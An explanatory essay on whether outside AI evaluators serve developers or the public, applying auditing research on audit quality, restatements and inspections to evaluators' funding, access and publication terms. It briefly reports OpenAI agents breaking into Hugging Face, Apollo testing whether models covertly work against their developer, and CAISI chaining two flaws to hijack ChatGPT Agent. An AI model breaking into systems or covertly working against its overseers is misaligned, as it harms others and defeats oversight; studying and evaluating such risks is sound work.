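# How outsiders can tell whether an AI evaluator serves developers or the public

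## What it means for an evaluator to serve developers or the public

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models built by a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and on questions that customers cannot answer by using the product, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would work against the people who run it. They often do this before the model goes on sale.

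The depth of testing varies widely. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, describes the institute's methods, which include automated question sets, tasks in which the model uses software tools on its own, experts who probe the model by hand, and trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only an internet search. The institute's lightest tier of testing takes a few days and gives it low confidence in the results, while its heaviest can take several weeks. Readers therefore learn little from being told only that an outside body tested a model.

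### Who does the testing

Independent research organisations have done much of the evaluation so far. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Why donate?* describes its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the agents that companies use in-house, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their makers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. Under the same round of agreements, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its own models.

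Two government institutes, UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time. When it worked, the attacker could control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

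The newest evaluators are commercial firms. In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Faculty also builds AI systems for governments, defence and health services, according to Accenture's press release.

### Two audiences

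All these organisations depend on both developers and the public, who want different things from them. Developers decide whether an evaluator sees a model before release, what it sees, and whether there will be another engagement (one agreed piece of work on a developer's model or practices). Sometimes they also pay the evaluator. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

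The other audience reads the result and includes governments, customers, investors and insurers. Few of them can test a frontier model themselves, so most can only decide whether to believe the report.

The same work often benefits both audiences. CAISI's discovery let OpenAI fix its product, which made the product's users safer. UK AISI says it wants both to verify companies' claims independently and to be "a constructive partner" to them. The two audiences' interests conflict when a finding is unwelcome and the developer cannot quickly fix the problem, or when the finding contradicts something the developer has told the public. Reporting such a finding only in a private memo would help the developer but no one else.

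An evaluator serves the developer in a worrying way when its published judgement shifts towards what the developer wants to be true. It serves the public when it would have published the opposite result just as readily. Harsh findings are poor evidence that an evaluator serves the public, because one that exaggerates dangers to win attention or donations also misleads people.

### Access as a form of payment

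The obvious safeguard is to refuse developers' money, and METR does. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them, that is, model usage it would otherwise have to pay for. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access and donations from individual employees of AI companies as examples. METR accepted such donations within limits at the time. It has since ruled them out but still receives free model access.

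A developer can give an evaluator free tokens, but access to unreleased models, training records and interviews with engineers matters more. An evaluator can pay to use a public model like anyone else, but it cannot buy this access, and without it the evaluator may be unable to do the work it exists to do. It also relies on this access to recruit staff, raise funds and build a reputation, and the developer can decline to renew it.

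An evaluator that relies on a developer for access has an incentive not to publish adverse findings, meaning conclusions unfavourable to the developer. Let V be the value of continued access to the evaluator, and let q be the amount by which publishing an adverse finding raises the chance of losing that access. Publishing the finding then means an average loss of q × V for the evaluator. This loss can be large even if no money changes hands and the developer makes no threat. The incentive exists as long as the evaluator believes q is above zero.

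The AI Evaluator Forum, a body of third-party evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum access, independence and transparency. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard cannot deal with the way the prospect of future access can influence an evaluator's current judgement. He illustrates this with a parable about an evaluator called Andy, who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no invitation to the next evaluation.

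Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reach a similar position in a different way. They classify philanthropic grants as resources that an evaluator controls, because the giver cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period, whereas they count credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, those that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data, funding or models never achieved more than partial independence. This is evidence about dependence, but it comes from a setting fairly different from that of the frontier companies. Adan and colleagues also claim that dependent researchers feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, but they take this from earlier theoretical work and did not measure it.

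Developers and evaluators also have reason to avoid flattering reports. Developers invite outsiders in partly to be believed, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust among the purposes of third-party assessment. An evaluator known for flattery does little to build that trust, so both sides lose something if its reports become predictably favorable. This incentive is weaker if outsiders can't spot the flattery.

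### Finding a fault and reporting it

Company auditors have long been in much the same position, since the company whose accounts they check is also their client. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo proposed a definition of audit quality that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2018), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count among the two most cited in the field. Audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In symbols:

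quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

An auditor's chance of discovering a breach depends on its skill, effort and access. Its chance of reporting the breach depends on its willingness to publish what it knows, and loyalty to the client weakens that willingness. The definition also works for AI evaluators if "breach" means a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard or a false safety claim.

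Suppose now that one evaluator finds 90 percent of the faults in the models it tests and reports 30 percent of those it finds. Another finds only 30 percent and reports 90 percent of them. Since 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, both have the same quality on DeAngelo's definition. For every 100 faults:

| | Skilled but silent evaluator | Candid but unskilled evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 90 | 30 |
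| Faults reported | 27 | 27 |
| Faults found and withheld | 63 | 3 |
| Faults never found | 10 | 70 |

Readers of either evaluator's published reports learn of only 27 of the 100 faults, yet the two evaluators need different remedies. Better staff and deeper access would help the candid evaluator a great deal but would only give the silent one more to withhold. Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's loyalty directly, so they need an indicator, something they can observe that stands in for it. That indicator has to reflect what share of the faults it finds the evaluator reports. A count of the faults an evaluator failed to mention mixes those it withheld with those it never found.

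A recent case shows what poor discovery can look like from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR researchers investigated with a colleague from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Disclosing that weakness is what a high reporting probability looks like in practice. If the investigators missed something, short access and too much material would be enough to explain it.

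The two terms in DeAngelo's formula, discovery and reporting, are not fully separate. A developer can make discovery less likely without corrupting anybody, by giving the evaluator less time or fewer records. An evaluator that wants to please the developer can also make discovery less likely, by choosing an easy test or avoiding the subject on which it expects bad news, and then truthfully report everything it found. This concealment falls under discovery, though its cause is loyalty to the developer. A good indicator has to catch it too, so it must cover what the evaluator chose to test and what it says it could not test.

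### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact (judging without bias) from independence in appearance (having no visible ties that would lead a reasonable observer to suspect bias). UK AISI refers to both when it writes that third-party evaluation can eliminate "real or perceived conflicts or biases". Adan and colleagues use a definition of independent evaluation based on independence in fact, under which evaluators exercise their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure.

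After Anthropic proposed METR as an overseer, Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also reported that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

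That is a serious charge about appearances, but it leaves open whether METR has ever softened a finding. Some of the ties may even improve its work. In making the case for fundraising, Barnes argues that METR needs people who understand how frontier companies train their models and who could otherwise work at one. Hiring them makes METR more likely to find problems but also makes it look less independent. Gyges could quote the disclosure only because METR made it, and an evaluator with the same friendships that disclosed less would look more independent.

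More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in September 2026 for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions were that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and that it should accept no payment "or other reward" contingent on its findings. Outsiders can check ownership, and sometimes business ties. The last condition is harder to check, because a renewed invitation could well be such a reward without being written into any contract.

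Appearing independent still matters. DeAngelo defines audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both find and report a breach, so an auditor whom nobody believes supplies little quality, however honest its work. But visible ties show only that an evaluator has a motive for bias.

### Why results alone do not settle the matter

Judging an evaluator by whether its verdicts hold up, instead of by its ties, is difficult, as decades of experience in auditing show. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that American audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. It estimates that the market value lost around the disclosure of serious accounting corrections is about 0.025 percent of the market's average annual value. Yet the regulator that inspects auditors reported a deficiency rate of 46 percent, which its chair called unacceptably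 high. These findings can both be true if most companies' accounts would have been sound even with careless auditors. Accounting researchers therefore rely on proxies such as going-concern opinions (published warnings that a company may not survive the next year) and restatements (formal corrections of published accounts), but Rajgopal and colleagues caution that the absence of a restatement does not prove that the audit was good.

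The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models have a serious fault, and that two evaluators would each find it 90 percent of the time. One is honest and reports every fault it finds. The other is captive to the developer and reports only 30 percent of them. Over 100 models, the honest evaluator will issue on average 95.5 clean reports and the captive one 98.65. A reader who initially thinks a report is equally likely to come from either evaluator should, if it is clean, put the chance that it came from the captive one at just under 51 percent. It would take 22 clean reports in a row to double the odds that the evaluator is captive. A single report of a serious fault is much stronger evidence, because the honest evaluator is more than three times as likely to issue one.

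These figures depend on how rare faults are assumed to be. If half of all models had a serious fault, a single clean report would raise the probability that the evaluator is captive from 50 to 61 percent, and a long run of clean reports would be strong evidence of captivity. Outsiders do not know the true rate of faults or how skilled the evaluator is. An honest evaluator that finds only 27 percent of faults will, over the years, produce the same mix of clean and adverse reports as the captive one.

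## How accounting researchers infer audit quality

Accounting researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A company's auditor publishes an opinion on its yearly accounts, and a favourable ("clean") opinion means the auditor believes the accounts present the company's finances fairly, without errors large enough to matter to investors. Almost every listed company gets a clean opinion, and auditors keep their working papers confidential, so researchers look for signs of good or bad auditing in published data.

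DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, observe that researchers use many proxies for audit quality with little guidance on how to choose among them. They also point out that audit quality is hard to separate from the quality of the company's own reporting, which may be sound whatever the auditor does.

### Outputs and inputs

Rajgopal and colleagues follow DeFond and Zhang in sorting the proxies into outputs and inputs. Outputs are the auditor's report and the accounts the auditor approved. Inputs are characteristics of the auditor and its dealings with the client. Most proxies bear on both parts of DeAngelo's definition, because a poor result can come from a lack of skill or independence.

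| Proxy | Type | What it may show about skill | What it may show about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | Output | The auditor recognised that the company was in trouble | The auditor published a warning the client did not want |
| Restatement | Output | The auditor missed an error | The auditor knew of the error and let it pass |
| Large accruals, or profits just above a target | Output | The auditor failed to question doubtful estimates | The auditor accepted them to please the managers |
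| Auditor size | Input | Large firms can spend more on training and technology | Large firms depend less on any one client |
| Audit fee | Input | A higher fee may pay for more work | A very high fee may make the client too valuable to upset |
| Audit fee as a share of all fees | Input | Little | A low share means the auditor has other business to lose |

Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not received in cash. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets reports a profit of $10 million but took in only $4 million in cash from its operations. Its accruals are $6 million, or 6 percent of its assets. Most accruals are legitimate, such as sales to customers who have received goods but not yet paid for them. But accruals depend on managers' estimates, which managers can skew to report a higher profit.

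Researchers use a statistical model to predict the accruals a company would normally have. They treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals, called discretionary accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation that the auditor should have stopped. That difference also includes the model's errors, and Rajgopal and colleagues describe proxies of this kind as "rife with measurement error and bias". A related proxy is a profit just above zero or just above last year's figure. Managers have a motive to turn a small loss into a small profit, and an obliging auditor may let them.

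Researchers who study auditor size usually compare the largest international firms with all the others. The large firms have more to lose from a damaged reputation or a lawsuit, which gives them reasons to resist a client. But a firm's size is the same for every audit it does, so researchers can't use it to tell the firm's good audits from its bad ones.

A high audit fee may mean that the auditor did more work, charged extra for the risk of a lawsuit, or grew attached to a lucrative client. To isolate independence, researchers divide the audit fee by the client's total payments to the auditor, including fees for services such as tax advice. A company that pays $3 million for its audit and $1 million for other services has a ratio of 0.75. Researchers also calculate what share of an auditor's fees in a city comes from one client, because DeAngelo's theory implies that auditors give way more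 readily to more important clients. The evidence on long relationships is mixed. An auditor that has served a company for many years knows it better but may have become too close to its managers.

### Going-concern opinions

An auditor adds a going-concern opinion to its annual report when it has substantial doubt that the client will survive, and the client's managers have to make their own assessment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates and inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists amendments that would coordinate the two assessments better.

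Clients dislike these opinions because lenders may refuse to renew a loan, suppliers may want cash in advance, and shareholders may sell, all of which can push a weak company closer to failure. A client may also leave for a more accommodating auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. Because the auditor risks losing the client, issuing the warning is a better test of independence than issuing a clean opinion.

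A simple count of warnings would mean little, since an auditor whose clients are all profitable should issue none. Researchers instead begin with companies whose published accounts show distress, such as losses or a drain of cash from operations. They then estimate how likely each company was to receive a warning, given its condition, and check whether some feature of the auditor changes that likelihood. In symbols:

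P(warning) = F(a + b × auditor feature + c × client's distress)

F turns any number into a probability. If the auditor feature is the share of fees from non-audit work, a negative b means that auditors with a larger share warn less often about equally distressed clients. *Audit reporting for going-concern uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013) also separates client factors from auditor factors in its review of what determines these opinions.

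The comparison depends on measuring distress accurately. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be larger or have more ways to raise money than their accounts suggest. Their auditors would then be right to warn less often, and researchers would mistake good judgement for bias.

In 2002 DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam used going-concern opinions to test whether fees for non-audit services impair an auditor's independence. They found no relation, according to Rajgopal and colleagues. In the same year, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies with higher non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals and more often beat earnings expectations by a small margin. Two studies published in 2003 found no such link with accruals.

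These results may be compatible. When a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, the people who lost money will ask why, but a generous estimate in the accruals may never be noticed. An auditor under pressure therefore has more reason to stand firm on the going-concern opinion than on the estimate. If auditors behave this way, a good record on going-concern opinions is weak evidence of how they behave on judgments that few people check.

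Researchers can check an auditor's opinion against what later happens to the company. An auditor can err by warning about a company that then survives or by not warning about one that then fails. How often it makes each error depends partly on its skill and partly on how much doubt about a company's survival it needs before it issues a warning.

Suppose 1,000 companies are in distress and 60 of them will go bankrupt within the year. Three auditors each assess all 1,000. They are about equally good at telling which companies are in the most danger, but they differ in how readily they warn.

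| | Lenient auditor | Moderate auditor | Self-protective auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 80 | 200 | 400 |
| Warned companies that survive | 56 (70%) | 164 (82%) | 352 (88%) |
| Failed companies that got no warning | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

The lenient auditor has the best record on false alarms, meaning warnings about companies that survived, but it failed to warn about most of the bankruptcies. The self-protective auditor missed the fewest bankruptcies, but it did so by warning about hundreds of companies that survived, some of which may have lost loans or customers as a result. Readers need both error rates to tell leniency from good judgement.

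Even when the moderate auditor issues a warning, the company survives 82 percent of the time. The warnings aren't necessarily mistaken, because the 18 percent failure rate is three times the rate among all 1,000 companies. A warning may also affect the outcome, by prompting managers to raise money in time or by frightening off lenders who would have kept the company alive.

### Restatements

A restatement counts against the auditor because the auditor gave reasonable assurance that the accounts contained no material misstatement, and the company has since acknowledged and corrected one. The original clean opinion was therefore wrong. The auditor either missed the error or knew about it and kept quiet, and outsiders can't tell which from the restatement alone.

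One restatement doesn't prove that an audit was careless, because auditors promise reasonable assurance, not certainty, and managers who forge documents can deceive a diligent auditor. Still, DeFond and Zhang, quoted by Doxey and colleagues, judge that restatements capture audit quality directly and have "little measurement error". *Understanding Audit Quality*, by Christensen, Glover and colleagues, reports a 2012 survey of 93 auditors and 102 investors, in which both groups named restatements as the most readily available public sign of a poor audit. The audit industry paid for the survey, and only about 5 percent of the investors approached took part. Christensen and colleagues also caution that a restatement may come too late to help investors make decisions.

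Undiscovered errors never lead to a restatement, and estimates of how many such errors exist vary widely. Doxey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg, who asked executives of large American companies about fraud in their firms' accounts over the past five years. None admitted to it when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so nobody has to admit to any one statement. With this method, they estimated the rate of fraud at 12.4 percent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 23.6 percent.

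Another study estimated that 41 percent of companies were materially misstating their accounts before the American audit reforms of 2002. It relied on the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which led others to examine its former clients' accounts much more closely.

Doxey and colleagues doubt that undetected errors are so common. They argue that errors tend to surface when companies change auditors and finance chiefs, and when short sellers, who profit if a share price falls, look for problems. They also cite a study of 6,702 cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, had sent a company written comments on its filings. Only 211 led to a restatement that seemed related to the SEC's questions. One of the four researchers holds a professorship named after the audit firm Ernst & Young, though the evidence they cite comes from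 other researchers. Neither side can settle the matter, because the data don't include undiscovered errors.

### Testing the proxies against known failures

A proxy is useful only if it goes along with bad auditing when someone has looked at the audit itself. Rajgopal and colleagues tested this with accusations against auditors. They collected 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 investor lawsuits that the courts had not dismissed, read each one, and sorted the allegations into 45 kinds of deficiency. The six most common were:

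- too little evidence (200 cases)
- lack of due professional care (177)
- an inappropriate opinion (156)
- poor planning and supervision (126)
- lack of independence from the client (122)
- a poor understanding of the client's internal controls (106)

They then tested which of 14 proxies predicted each of the six allegations. The accused group had 344 company-years (one company in one year). The comparison group had 3,935 company-years in which the SEC or investors took action against the company's managers but not its auditor. This comparison is sensible because both groups had accounting trouble and differ in whether anyone blamed the auditor.

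When Rajgopal and colleagues put all the proxies into one model, only restatements predicted all six allegations in the expected direction. Two others predicted five, with allegations less likely if audit work made up a larger share of the auditor's fees from the client, or if the auditor was the leading specialist in the client's industry in that city. The largest audit firms were less likely to face three of the allegations. Total accruals predicted all six when tested alone but only one alongside the other proxies. A low profit predicted fewer allegations, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

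They also measured how well the proxies separated accused audits from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the allegation of too little evidence, a model with restatements and basic facts about the company scored 0.676, and replacing restatements with accruals lowered the score to 0.631. For the allegation about internal controls, basic facts alone scored 0.631, and adding all the proxies raised this to 0.805. That is a real improvement, but the scores measure how well the models fit the cases used to build them, not how well they would predict new ones.

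The allegations are also an imperfect standard. Nearly all the cases were settled without a court ruling on whether the accusations were true, and the sample contains only extreme failures. The evidence on independence is the hardest to interpret. The fee ratio was associated with allegations that an auditor lacked independence, but on its own it did not significantly improve the prediction. Part of the association may also arise because lawyers who want to show that an auditor was too close to a client will naturally point to large consulting fees.

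Daniel Aobdia used a better standard, the PCAOB's inspections of individual audits. PCAOB inspectors review an audit's working papers and decide whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion. They can find an audit deficient even if the accounts turn out to be correct, so their verdict depends much less than a restatement does on how honest or careful the client was.

In a working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia matched public data to 3,997 inspected company-years from 2003 to 2012, 27 percent of which had deficiencies. A restatement raised the probability of a deficiency by 11 percent, and a profit of zero or just above raised it by 7 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in discretionary accruals raised it by only 2 percent. Even if the restatement figure means 11 percentage points, it would bring the average probability to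 only about 38 percent, so inspectors would still have found no deficiencies in most audits of companies that restated their accounts.

Inspectors found more deficiencies in audits that included a going-concern opinion, which earlier work had treated as a sign of a good audit. Aobdia's explanation is that investors will find it harder to sue an auditor who has issued this warning, so the auditor may do less work. He also allows that failing companies may simply keep poor records that are hard to audit. Rajgopal and colleagues had expected going-concern opinions to signal poor auditing, but found that they did not help predict allegations that the auditor had gathered too little evidence. Researchers who use this proxy therefore disagree about whether more going-concern opinions are a good or a bad sign.

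Together, the public measures explained only 6 to 15 percent of the likelihood that inspectors would find a deficiency. This may understate their value, since inspectors look only at selected parts of an audit and could miss poor work elsewhere. With thousands of audits, researchers can use weak proxies like these to detect an average difference between two groups of auditors, but an investor looking at one company learns little from them.

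*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia 2019), the published version of the study, added the results of audit firms' own internal inspections. Of fifteen proxies, only restatements, whether the audited company met or just beat zero profit, and audit fees were associated with both the PCAOB's findings and the firms' findings. Seven others were associated with one set of findings, and five with neither.

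Restatements were the only proxy that did well in both Aobdia's research and that of Rajgopal and colleagues. Their findings on small profits differ, but so do their definitions. Aobdia looked at companies whose profit was zero or just above it. Rajgopal and colleagues counted any company whose profit was below 3 percent of its assets, which also seems to include companies making a loss.

### The rule on audit metrics

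Researchers can only use input proxies that auditors or companies disclose. Data on audit fees, for example, became widely available only after 2002. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules, since withdrawn, that would have made audit firms disclose performance metrics on their larger audits, according to *PCAOB Withdraws Audit Firm Reporting Requirements* (2025). Investor advocates had long wanted more consistent information to use when shareholders vote on a company's auditor, as Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules* reports.

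The accounting industry objected, and the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, warned that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). The rules needed the SEC's approval. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records that the PCAOB submitted them on 22 November 2024 and withdrew them on 11 February 2025, a month before the SEC's deadline for a decision. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the PCAOB wanted any final version to have the support of the SEC, which had changed greatly under the Trump administration.

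In June 2026, the PCAOB asked the public what its priorities should be, and the metrics were among the old projects it reopened for comment (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). It revised its agendas around the start of October (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*). It has not proposed a new rule, but it now lists the metrics as a research project and plans to ask investors and company audit committees which ones, "if any", they would find useful.

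### What the proxies depend on

These proxies work as well as they do because the law requires American listed companies to publish audited accounts every year, along with the auditor's opinion. An auditor therefore can't hide an unwelcome opinion, and when a company fails, anyone can check whether its last audit report contained a warning. If auditors could choose which opinions to publish, an auditor with few published warnings might have healthy clients, or it might have kept its warnings private.

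Researchers can also list each auditor's clients and identify the distressed ones from their accounts. Without that list, they could count an auditor's warnings but could not calculate a rate. In the example above, 80 warnings look lenient only because researchers know that 1,000 companies were distressed.

Accounting researchers can judge an audit by a later event outside the auditor's control, such as a bankruptcy or a restatement. Doxey and colleagues point out that checking an audit opinion requires knowing the true state of the accounts, but anyone who knew that beforehand wouldn't need an audit. A bankruptcy or restatement reveals some of the truth afterwards. Bankruptcy is the cleaner test because it comes within a fixed period and a company can't easily conceal it. A restatement may take years and depends partly on the company's willingness to admit an error.

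Finally, a regulator, the PCAOB, inspects some of the audits. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors are experienced former auditors who usually spend about a week on each audit. In a survey that Aobdia cites, partners at large audit firms said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose. Auditors who can predict an inspection may prepare for it. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit firms' internal inspections are often predictable and that audit teams concentrate their effort on the audits that will be inspected.

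Inspections reveal problems that no later event would have exposed. Doxey and colleagues count 4,412 audits that PCAOB inspectors found deficient between August 2004 and July 2021, but only 233 restatements that resulted from those inspections, or about 5 percent. NACD, the American association of corporate directors, published an industry count for the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Between 2009 and 2022, inspectors examined 4,668 of these firms' audits and found 31 percent deficient, but fewer than 1 percent of the 4,668 led to a major restatement. An outsider who relied on restatements alone would have mistaken nearly all of the deficient audits for good ones.

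The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds but does not name the companies whose audits had them, and Aobdia needed confidential data for his tests. The PCAOB also selects audits it considers risky for inspection, so its deficiency rate does not represent audits in general.

The inspections depend on politics. The SEC has removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and made deep cuts to board pay, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the new chair, Jim Logothetis, plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control. That may be a better way to supervise audit firms, but it would leave researchers with fewer verdicts on individual audits to test their proxies against.

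## Terms of engagement: payment, access and control over publication

An AI evaluator's equivalent of the audit fee is its terms of engagement, which set who pays it, what its staff may see, and who can change its report. Developers and evaluators mostly decide for themselves how much of these terms to publish.

These terms are input indicators. Outsiders can often read them before the evaluator has found anything, when neither side could have written them to suit a particular result. They bear on both parts of DeAngelo's definition, since narrow access makes problems harder to discover, and a developer with the power to cut the report can limit what readers learn even if the evaluator is candid.

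Suppose an evaluator finds ten faults and wants to report them all. Four are in models that the developer uses only internally, and the contract forbids publishing results about those. Two more rest on conversations with employees that the developer won't confirm, so the evaluator reports four. The captive evaluator from the earlier example, which reports 30 percent of the faults it finds, would report three. Readers could hardly tell the two apart from the reports alone, but if they also knew the contract, they would see why the candid evaluator had reported so little.

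### The engagements and the standards

An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let such evaluators in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture six days later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by 15 October a team from METR had also started receiving "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

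Both developers had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the accord does not specify how evaluators should work.

Two documents fill part of that gap. Evaluators can use AEF-1 as a template for describing the conditions they worked under. Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, were early to adopt it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the researchers' open letter of 18 September, sets out five conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. Its signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of terms they would like to see standardised and enforced, and add that far more work is necessary.

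### Who pays

The signatories allow payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, and they want funding arrangements that would keep an evaluator operating after it reached unflattering conclusions. A flat fee agreed in advance meets the first condition, but the developer can still decline to hire the evaluator again.

METR has the strictest policy on payment. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and The Straits Times reported that it would use its own funding for its work at Anthropic. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 announcement. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI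 Office. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a single engagement. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

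Accenture's arrangement is different because Anthropic pays for its work directly, citing the importance and urgency of the task, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. These are planned investments, not fees, so they don't show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic.

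### Other business with the developer

The open letter rules out evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. This resembles the accountants' concern about consulting fees.

Accenture is paid to help companies and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses use AI, but it also gives Accenture a reason to want its customers to trust the models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to Accenture's clients, and they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damaging report on Claude would therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. A partnership of that size very likely counts as significant business, though the letter does not define "significant".

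Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it has less to lose from upsetting one. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still have an interest in selling AI.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. This suggests its owners valued their independence, but they also know how much the company may be worth to OpenAI. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. If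 he is right, the engagement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn little from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

### What evaluators may examine

Under the letter's condition on access, embedded evaluators should see the same relevant systems and data as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk candidly to staff one to one. The signatories allow exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

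Six employees of the evaluator METR have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

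Of these exceptions, the letter clearly allows only the one for customer data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question about risk requires them. METR also prevents its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

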